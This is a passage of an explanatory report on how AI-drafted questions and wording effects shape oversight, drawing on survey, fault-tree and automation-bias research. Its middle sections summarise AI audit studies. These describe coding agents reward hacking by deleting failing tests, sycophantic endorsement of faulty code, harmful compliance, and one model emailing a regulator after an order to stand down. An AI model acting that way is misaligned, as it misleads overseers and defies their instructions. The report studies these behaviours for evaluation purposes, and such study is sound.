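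The feature also doesn't identify subjects that nobody has asked about. Martin Wrigley, another Liberal Democrat and one of the heaviest users of written questions, wants MPs to see similar questions before they submit their own, so that they can build on an existing answer or ask about something else. He said he would rather put 15 different questions to a minister than have colleagues ask the same one 15 times. Used this way, the same kind of software could widen the range of subjects MPs ask about.

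### AI text in the US Congress

In the United States, the available figures cover speeches and other documents. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, through a commercial AI detector. It flagged 25% of the documents members submitted in the latest three months studied. AI use spread largely as staff moved between offices, which suggests that aides often bring the habit with them.

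Decker also found that AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than others, even after accounting for the legislator's ideology. Chatbots may have shifted the content away from what members would have said. But aides who use AI may also hold different views from those who don't, or write about different subjects. These figures do not cover committee hearings, where members of Congress do most of their questioning of officials and company executives.

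There is no known documented case in either country of a legislator using AI to draft questions for an AI company or about AI policy. The nearest example in the British hearings is Wrigley's series of questions to ministers about the National Health Service's use of software from Palantir, a data and AI company. He said he wrote his questions without AI.

### More questions and less time for each

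Extra questions can improve scrutiny, whoever drafts them. Obese-Jecty used written questions to prepare for a debate on animal research, a subject outside his expertise, and a chatbot could help a less confident MP do the same. Some officers in Worthy's survey said AI had made information requests more to the point. Experienced questioners may gain less. Jenna Corderoy, an investigative reporter who specialises in such requests, told the committee that ChatGPT's drafts were more general and wordier than her own.

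The extra work falls first on the clerks. Nick Beech, a senior clerk, recalled a manager telling him ten years ago that 30 good questions was a good job done, and said the figure is now 130. Clerks have deliberately responded to the higher volume by querying fewer questions, only 6% in the current session, so they have fewer conversations in which they might improve a weak one. Beech gave the example of an MP who asked how much a department had spent on "funding terrorism". Beech wanted to find out which organisation the MP had in mind, because asking whether the department had funded it might have produced a useful answer.

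Officials then have to write the answers. The health department answered 76% of ordinary written questions on time in summer 2025 but only 60% later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Chair to the Department of Health and Social Care* (2026). The department blamed the increase in the number of questions. The government estimates that all answers in 2025 cost about £18.5 million, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Leader of the House of Commons* (2026). That assumes £230 a question, a 2012 estimate adjusted for inflation.

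Campbell believes the volume of questions also makes answers worse. Opposition MPs argue that evasive answers force them to ask again. Both can be true, in which case AI could worsen the cycle by making it easier to send another question. Officials may also be using AI to reply, but the government told the House of Lords in February 2026 that it keeps no figures on this, according to Parallel Parliament.

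No published study appears to have measured whether the range of subjects grew along with the number of questions. Sky News' sources complained of a "random variety of subjects", which would imply that AI had broadened the range if they were right that AI was used to write the questions. The same sources also called some questions generic, which fits the view that AI narrows the range. Sky News' figures for individual departments can't settle this, because a single department covers hundreds of subjects. Questions to the health, home, education and housing departments each rose by between 92% and 101%, compared with 84% overall.

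Researchers could get better evidence from material that is already public by sorting the questions by subject and counting how many distinct subjects MPs raised each month before and after the surge. To attribute any change to AI, they would also need to know which MPs used it and what those MPs would have asked otherwise. Without AI, many MPs would still have asked questions suggested by others, since researchers, party officials and charities were suggesting them long before chatbots did.

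## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Sorting parliamentary questions by subject would show what MPs ask about but not how they ask it, and two questions on the same subject can get quite different answers. Survey researchers have measured the effect of wording for more than 80 years with the split ballot. They divide people at random into two groups, give each group a different wording of the same question and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

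### "Forbid" and "not allow"

The classic example is a 1941 experiment in which Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, yet *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that 62% would not allow the speeches and only 46% would forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives the figures as 75% and 54%, apparently because it leaves out people with no opinion.

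Klein and colleagues' Many Labs project retested 13 psychological effects with 36 separate groups, 6,344 people in all. Ten of the effects replicated consistently, including Rugg's, which was larger than in 1941.

The gap between wordings is sometimes smaller. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, reports two results from a 1989 American survey. When asked about marriages between black and white people, 32% would not allow them and 19% would forbid them. The figures for a speech by an admitted communist were almost the same, at 35% and 34%. Frankovic describes double-digit gaps as the exception in polling.

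Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's view that the word "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". Frankovic adds that "allow" can suggest approval as well as permission, and that people without strong opinions may endorse neither version. Someone who says no to both questions would then be declining to take a side more than contradicting themselves.

A related experiment shows that the effect of a word depends on the audience. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said that someone opposed to all religion should be allowed to speak in their community. When the question said "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% agreed. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the test with 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries. Adding "freedom" raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan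 and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The effect appeared only where people attach particular importance to freedom.

The order of questions can change answers more than the choice of a single word. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that their country should admit communist reporters, but 73% said so if they had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. This effect also replicated in the Many Labs data as a whole, although only 36% of the individual samples showed it clearly. An AI system that drafts a list of questions also sets their order, and an official may never think to change it.

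### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first group of 152 read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

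In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation, prospect theory, assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of saving lives grows with the square root of their number. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. Deaths follow the same curve, but with negative values. Losing 400 people for certain feels like −20, while a two-in-three chance of losing 600 feels like −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The theory also holds that people give moderate and high probabilities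 less weight than they should, which strengthens both preferences.

The Many Labs project also found this effect, and its size varied little across samples. It is less clear how to interpret the effect. In the first version, readers are told that 200 people will be saved, but not what happens to the other 400. A reader who takes this to mean "at least 200" has good reason to prefer that programme, and so has not made the mistake the experiment seems to reveal.

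### The verb in a question about a car crash

Both of those experiments asked for opinions or choices, but Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, asked about a fact. They showed 45 students seven films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted" each other. Nine students got each verb. The average estimate was 40.8 miles an hour for "smashed" and 31.8 for "contacted". Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the true speed made less difference than the verb. The average estimates were 37.7 for the crash at 20 miles an hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two at 40.

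In a second experiment, with 150 students, those whose question used "smashed" gave an average estimate of 10.5 miles an hour, compared with 8.0 for "hit", a difference that only just reached statistical significance. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 who had read "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer had considered two explanations for the speed estimates: the verb might tip an unsure witness towards a higher number, or it might change the memory itself. They took the reports of broken glass as a sign that the verb had changed the memory.

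Of the three findings, the verb's effect on memory is the most alarming for anyone who interviews witnesses, and it has held up worst. In *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024) list three earlier studies that found no effect of the verb, and others that found it only in some settings or age groups. They found no overall effect in their own experiments with 1,204 people, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". People who wrote longer descriptions of the crash before answering were less likely to be swayed by the verb, which fits the idea that a fuller memory is harder to distort. That result came from an exploratory analysis, though, so it is weaker evidence than the lack of an overall effect.

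The effect of wording ranges from a gap of 50 percentage points in the disease problem to nothing at all, so knowing that wording matters in general is little help in predicting how much it will matter for a particular question.

### When the wording carries information

Some wording effects are sensible responses to what the wording implies. Holmes and colleagues cite a study in which people valued a basketball player more highly when told he "makes 60%" of his free throws than when told he "misses 40%". The figures are equivalent, but people tend to mention what a player makes when he is better than average, so a listener can reasonably infer from the wording that he is good. The difference disappeared among people who knew a lot about professional basketball and did not need the hint.

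Answer options can also influence what people report. In a 1985 experiment, which the Many Labs project later replicated, people reported watching more television when the highest option was "more than four and a half hours" a day than when it was "more than two and a half hours". They seem to have taken the options as a guide to what is normal.

This reply defends the reasoning of the person who answers, but the answer can still be misleading. A driver who hears a police officer say that two cars "smashed" may reasonably suppose that the officer has seen the wrecks. If the driver then gives a higher speed, part of the estimate has come from the officer, who may treat it as independent evidence. An AI drafter makes this worse because its wording may reflect nothing about the case. A chatbot may write "How do you prevent the model from misleading users?" simply because questions are often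 phrased that way, and the company could fairly conclude that the regulator already accepts that the company prevents this.

### Changing what the auditor model reads

The wording of a survey question affects the person who answers it, while the wording of an AI test affects the target model first and then the overseer who reads the transcript or score. The overseer usually sees results from only one version of the test and has no second group to compare them with. Petri adds another stage, because the auditor model's own reading can affect how it words the test.

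*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) varied what the auditor model was given to read and measured how the target's scores changed. It audited only coding agents, and it looked at three behaviours. In harmful compliance, the agent builds something harmful because the request looks like an ordinary part of the job. In reward hacking, it makes a project's checks pass without doing the work they check. In sycophancy, it endorses a defective code change because the user wants it to.

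Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested two targets, Grok 4.5 and the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each of the four pairs ran 20 audits per behaviour in each condition. Three other models scored every transcript from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more of the bad behaviour, and the researchers averaged their scores.

The seed instruction for each behaviour had the same wording in all three conditions. In the first, the auditor received only that instruction. In the second, it could also browse the code of a real program that checks database scripts for security problems. Earlier work had found that real code makes staged audits more realistic. In the third, the auditor could read transcripts of the target model taking a published benchmark on a similar behaviour, and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Slater and colleagues expected the transcripts to help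 by showing the auditor what had and had not worked on that target before.

For reward hacking, the average scores were as follows.

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

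The transcripts raised the score in every pair. The codebase lowered it in the two pairs where Grok 4.5 was the auditor. The other two pairs already scored so near the bottom of the scale that they could barely drop further. The choice of auditor mattered even with nothing extra to read. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol ran the audit and 3.9 when Grok 4.5 did.

Slater and colleagues then reran the reward-hacking audits with the abstract but no transcripts, and most of the increase remained. The one-paragraph abstract mentions that a model may delete failing tests instead of fixing the fault. It also explains how to make a task impossible by setting tests that contradict the written instructions, so an auditor that has read it knows how to set up the audit. The transcripts, which are lengthy records of the target's own behaviour, were supposed to be the useful part, but they added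 only a little, mostly when Grok 4.5 was the target.

The drop with the codebase is harder to explain. The files may have confined the auditor to an ordinary project in which the target had little reason to cheat, or the target may have cheated less because the scene was more convincing. The judges' realism ratings rose from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5 in the same two pairs where the reward-hacking scores fell, but both explanations would predict that. If the first is right, the codebase weakened the test, but if the second is right, it corrected a test that had exaggerated the problem.

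Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok 4.5's from about 3.4 to 5.0. Harmful compliance had only two pairs to compare, because GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked its audits as a possible cybersecurity risk unless the auditor had the codebase. The codebase cut the score from 6.5 to 3.8 in one pair and made no difference in the other.

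The increase for reward hacking also disappeared when the behaviour was described differently. Slater and colleagues took five seed instructions from an earlier study by Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, which define reward hacking in different terms, and ran them on the same four pairs. The transcripts no longer raised the scores, but access to code, this time a whole library, still lowered them in three pairs. When the researchers rescored the same conversations with the earlier study's yes-or-no standard, neither effect was statistically significant, so this change in the results came from the scoring alone.

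The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each group had only 20 audits and no human judges checked the models' scores, but the increase from 1.7 to 6.1 is too large to be noise. The audits that scored 6.1 are more informative for an overseer who wants to know whether Grok 4.5 can be induced to cheat. Neither figure measures how often it would cheat in ordinary use.

### Rewriting the auditor's messages

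Slater and colleagues changed what the auditor read but let it write its own messages. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked on the messages directly. Before each step of a Petri audit, the auditor drafted several versions of its message, and a copy of the target model criticised them and picked the one that looked most like real use. The researchers ran 149 seed instructions this way on four targets.

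Rewriting changed the audits in much the same way for every target, making them longer, less blunt and more gradual. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 had scored badly largely because it took drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after a blunt order to stand down. The gentler audits never included that order. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the original audits stated the harm openly, but it often went along when the new ones made the harm part of routine work. A change of tone could therefore change how an overseer ranks models by score.

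Rewriting could also change what a question tested. GPT-5.5's criticism took the audit's purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so its audits drifted further from their instructions. Anyone who asks a chatbot to make a draft question sound more natural may therefore get one that reads better but tests something else.

### What carries over from surveys

The survey evidence applies most directly when overseers question people. An engineer who recalls a test from memory is in roughly the position of a survey respondent, and the order and wording of the questions could affect the reply. Accidental effects of wording are probably smaller in a company's written answer to a regulator, because lawyers and specialists prepare it with documents in front of them and have an interest in the outcome, whereas the participants in these experiments answered quickly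 with nothing at stake. A company is more likely to use the wording deliberately, since it can answer only the literal question.

The gain and loss experiments are relevant to how overseers read results. "The model refused 99% of harmful requests" and "the model complied with one harmful request in a hundred" report the same result, but the first sounds like better news. Knowing the field might protect an experienced evaluator, as it protected the basketball fans, but the physicians who reversed their choices on the disease problem were experts too. None of these studies tested people who read AI evaluations.

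The psychological explanations do not transfer to the target model. A model may respond differently to "forbid" and "allow", but establishing that would take tests on the model, not a finding about Americans in 1941. One general result even seems to be reversed for models. In the Many Labs data, which effect the researchers were studying predicted its size far better than which group of people took part. In Slater and colleagues' audits, however, the effect of the extra material differed between pairs of models for all three behaviours, so a wording that works well on one target can't be assumed to work on the next.

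The split ballot also works on AI models, and it works better on them than on people. A tester can put both versions of a question to the same model in separate conversations without either influencing the other, whereas a person's answer to the first version affects their answer to the second. Ahlqvist and colleagues took a step in this direction by adding a rephrased copy of each of the 12 seed instructions in their coding tests, so that the results would depend less on exact wording.

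None of this shows that an AI drafter words questions worse than a person does. Slater and colleagues used seed instructions that people had written, and the scores still swung widely. The risk is that an AI drafter may phrase hundreds of questions in the same style, which could push every result in the same direction. When several people write questions separately, their habits of wording partly cancel out. The official who writes a subject beside each question would not notice the problem. When Grok 4.5 audited itself, its reward-hacking score was 1.3 in one condition and 9.1 in another, but the official's list would include reward hacking in both cases.

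## Do people notice what a list of questions leaves out?

An official who labels each drafted question by subject can see which subjects repeat, but has to think of the missing ones unaided. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people do similar tasks, in which they see part of a list and have to judge or recall the rest. The lists contained causes, opinions or words rather than questions for an AI company.

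### Reasons why a car won't start

The best-known experiment used a fault tree, a diagram with a system's failure at the top and branches below that group the possible causes by type. If the person drawing the tree forgets a branch, the system looks safer than it is. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested whether people allow for missing branches.

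*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and figures for a study that used a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, with specific faults such as corroded battery terminals listed underneath. A seventh branch read "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

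One group of 93 students saw the full tree, another 29 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and another 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All of them read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A student who fully allowed for the missing branches would have moved all of those branches' delays into "all other problems".

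| Cause of delay (per 100) | Full tree | No starting, ignition or mischief | No battery, fuel or engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
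| What "all other problems" should have been | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students with the full tree attributed a total of 39.0 delays to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 to "all other problems". Students who could not see those three branches should have put all 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put 14.0 there. That is only 6.2 more than the full-tree group, or 16% of the 39 missing delays. They spread nearly all the rest over the battery, fuel and engine branches, which rose from 53.3 delays to 85.7. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches moved 28% of those branches' delays to "all other problems".

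A second study found the same pattern. People who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. An overseer with a short list of dangers might make both mistakes, giving the listed dangers too much weight and trusting the system as a whole too much.

The researchers then repeated the test with garage mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without starting, ignition and mischief. The mechanics' figure for "all other problems" should have risen from 6.0 to 44.1, but it reached only 21.5. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing delays to "all other problems" and students with the same tree moved 16%, although the difference is uncertain with groups this small. Still,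 the mechanics all knew that cars have ignition systems, and they failed to account for more than half of the missing delays.

Nobody compared these estimates with records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that people's answers were inconsistent, but not which were right. Seeing the full tree may have led students to exaggerate rare causes. Students with the full tree blamed the battery for only 26 delays, while those with the shortened tree blamed it for 43, close to the mechanics' 41 on the full tree. But students with the shortened tree still attributed only 14 delays to "all other problems", when the mechanics' estimates imply about 44.

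Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people rated a branch as more important when it was split into two branches. Adding detail under the branches made little difference. In the invented draft of twelve questions for a developer, six were about refusals. If the finding carries over, an official who reads that draft may think refusals matter more than theft or copyright, only because the drafter split refusals into more questions.

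### Forgotten, misfiled or trusted

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the missing delays. One is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who read "ignition system" remember faults they have had, but nothing in particular comes to mind when they read "all other problems."

Another explanation is ambiguity about where a fault belongs. A student who sees no ignition branch may still think of a faulty spark plug but count it under "other engine problems", in which case the fault has been recategorized, not forgotten.

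The last is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, so "all other problems" should be small. That would be a sensible inference, like the one the basketball novices made when they took "makes 60%" as a hint that the player was good.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations, availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and they separately observed people thinking of causes and sorting causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the error, even though people had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should contain.

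This makes the simplest precaution, warning officials that a chatbot's draft may be incomplete, less promising. A warning would work well if people overlooked missing subjects because they trusted the source. It helps less if they can't think of the missing subjects, and the students had in effect been warned already.

### Asking people for more causes

If people underestimate missing causes because those causes don't come to mind, making people search for them should reduce the error. Dubé-Rioux and Russo tested this in 1988 with hospitality managers, who also underestimated the "all other" branch of a shortened tree. The error shrank when the managers had to come up with further causes themselves.

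The best number of causes to ask for is less clear. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who generated fewer causes gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who generated more. Producing a long list felt difficult, and people apparently took that difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. Only people who knew little about the subject judged this way, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

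Suppose a newcomer at a regulator has to find ten subjects missing from a draft and gets stuck after four. The newcomer may wrongly conclude that the list is now nearly complete. But the regulator still gains four subjects, a benefit the experiments did not count because they measured only people's estimates.

The subjects people add will also tend to be the ones they have heard about most. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. Diabetes killed about twice as many Americans as homicide, but people estimated nearly four times as many deaths from homicide as from diabetes. In alternate months of one year, two newspapers on opposite coasts reported 278 and 208 homicide deaths, and only one diabetes death between them. The newspapers may have shaped their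 readers' beliefs, or printed what readers already cared about.

An official who extends a draft from memory may therefore add whatever has recently been in the news. This could fill some of a chatbot's gaps, since Allaham and Diakopoulos found that GPT-4 missed several subjects that news articles covered. But neither the official nor the chatbot is likely to mention a danger that has received little public attention.

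### Printed answers in opinion surveys

Survey researchers study a similar problem when they compare closed questions, which come with a list of answers, with open questions, which people answer in their own words. *Other Problems with Polls*, part of an online psychology textbook, describes an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what children most need to learn to prepare for life. Of the people given a list that included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% of those without a list gave that answer.

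A list can dominate people's answers even when they are free to ignore it. In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers read one group a list of four problems that people seldom mention (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and said they could name a different one. About 60% still picked one of the four, compared with about 2% of the group that had no list. Without the list, most of the first group would presumably have named something else.

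An official who receives a chatbot's draft and an invitation to add anything else is in much the same position. The official may feel free to add questions but still choose from the ones provided.

The open question doesn't always give the true answer. Someone who chooses "to think for themselves" from a list may value it deeply but not have thought of saying it. In that case, the list brought out a real opinion that the open question missed. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) explains that experiments of this kind usually can't settle which version is better, because they compare two sets of answers with each other rather than with an independent record of what people believe. For factual questions, lists do help people remember. Media researchers who show people a list of newspapers get more reports of reading them, though some of the extra reading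 may have happened before the period in question.

Open questions nevertheless seem, on balance, to pick up what people care about, as Geer (1991) found in an experiment reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* Geer adds that closed questions became the norm because their answers are cheaper to process, not because open questions had proved to be poor measures of opinion.

A list gets people to consider what is on it, but it is a poor way to find out what else they would have raised. Someone who sees only the results may not realise that anything is missing. *Other Problems with Polls* gives the example of an advertisement reporting that more doctors recommended Bayer, a brand of aspirin. The doctors had chosen between Bayer, Nuprin, Tylenol and Tylenol II, and cheap generic aspirin was not an option.

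### When part of a list blocks the rest

A draft might not only fail to remind the official of missing subjects but also make them harder to recall. In a typical memory experiment, people study a list of words and then try to remember them. Those given a few of the words as a hint often recall fewer of the remaining words than those given no hint. Psychologists call this part-list cuing impairment. According to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, they first dismissed it as a quirk of procedure, but five decades of studies have shown it to be very robust.

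*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews competing explanations for why seeing some words from a list as hints makes the others harder to recall. The hint words may keep coming to mind and block the others. People may silently recall the hint words first, which suppresses the rest. Or the hints may disrupt the order in which people had planned to recall the list.

The explanations differ on what should happen when the hint is taken away. If the hint only disrupted people's plan for recalling the words, they should recover once it is gone. They did recover when they had learned the words as a connected set, but not when they had learned them with few connections. An experienced evaluator's knowledge of AI risks is presumably well connected, so putting the draft aside for an hour might undo the harm. A beginner who has just read a list of risks might not recover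 so easily.

Hints can also help. When people had loosely connected words to recall, a hint impaired their memory after a few minutes but improved it after 48 hours. Lehmer and Bäuml suggest that by then people no longer had in mind the setting where they learned the words, and that the hint brought it back. An official trying to remember a report from last year may benefit in the same way. *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* notes that researchers have found hints both harming and helping recall of general knowledge, as well as of recent events. Nobody appears to have tested people recalling subjects for an audit, so a draft could either help or impair their recall.

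In Choi and colleagues' study, the policy experts who received GPT-4's list ended with fewer topics than the pair without one. Impaired recall may be one reason, although they were reading interviews rather than relying on memory.

Colleagues can have a similar effect on one another. A group that recalls a list together remembers more than any one member would alone, but less than the same number of people working separately and combining their answers. Each person's suggestions seem to interrupt the others' trains of thought. A regulator with three specialists would probably find more of the subjects missing from the chatbot's draft by asking each specialist for a separate list than by holding one meeting about the draft.

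### What an overseer has that the students lacked

People in the fault-tree studies estimated how often things go wrong, but they weren't asked to name what was missing. A mechanic who put too few delays under "all other problems" might have pointed out the missing ignition system at once if asked. An official who deliberately looks for gaps could therefore do much better than these figures suggest. But the students had one advantage, because their diagram included a line for everything it left out. The chatbot's twelve questions end with the model's limits and give no sign that other subjects exist.

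Overseers may also know their subject better. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, but they too didn't fully account for what was missing. Knowledge may help overseers of AI less than it helped mechanics, because cars had been failing to start in familiar ways for decades, while a new AI model may fail in ways that no evaluator has seen.

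An overseer with several weeks can return to a draft, consult colleagues and compare it with published taxonomies. Engineers with these advantages have still missed important dangers. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. We know about such cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often experts overlook a danger.

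People may also trust a draft from an AI system more than a printed diagram, and those who rely on automated aids tend to miss problems the aids don't point out.

Colleagues who share an official's training may miss the same subjects the official does, but an opponent has a reason to look for them. In *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, Schuman (2012) recalls that a medical society requested a survey on the use of animals from pounds in research. Schuman agreed only on the condition that an opponent of the practice help write the questionnaire. The two sides decided together which issues to include and how to word them, but they couldn't agree on the wording of two questions. Schuman tested both versions of each, and the choice of wording clearly changed the answers to one of them.

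## Do people catch the faults in a machine's work?

An official who has often had useful help from a chatbot may follow its draft without looking much further. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an official has the text of a law at hand but still sends a developer a question that misstates it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when an official never asks how a developer's staff use a model because the draft did not mention it.

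### Students in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

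Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

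Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events. Only the students with the aid received its wrong instructions, and they followed about 65% of them, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about a fifth of the events, though students might well have stopped trusting an aid that failed so often.

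The students guessed on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith does not fully explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that apparent complacency may often result from complex decisions under uncertainty. A student busy with a joystick may reasonably decide not to check every gauge when the aid is usually right.

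Professional pilots made commission errors too. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots explaining their decisions also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An official's account of how carefully they checked a chatbot's draft may be unreliable for the same reason.

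### Warnings, partners and reminders

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Teaching students about omission and commission errors cut their commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. No other remedy reduced commission errors significantly, and none reduced omission errors. Having a partner affected neither kind of error, though the partner also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do.

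Another of Skitka's studies suggests why people follow wrong instructions. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. They also read how reliable each source was, then chose which engine to shut down. They usually went with the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and dismiss it. However, it is easier to weigh two sources on paper than while flying.

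### Does experience help?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The conclusion about training needs qualifying, because Skitka's training removed about a third of the commission errors.

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviewed studies of healthcare and other fields and pooled four healthcare experiments. In those four, wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a margin of error from 11% to 44%. Clinicians made wrong decisions in 54% of cases with bad advice and 42% of cases without it, so many of them would have made the same mistake anyway. In four other studies, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11%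 of cases after using a computer system. Such systems can still be worth having, since in one of these studies correct answers rose from 29% to 50% even though 7% of answers went from right to wrong.

Goddard found that people new to a task were generally more likely to follow bad advice, though they also gained the most from using an aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The most experienced resisted bad advice more often but still got most of these mammograms wrong. Few hospitals would keep using a tool that was wrong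 this often, so these figures do not measure how often radiologists make such errors at work.

### Wrong answers from language models

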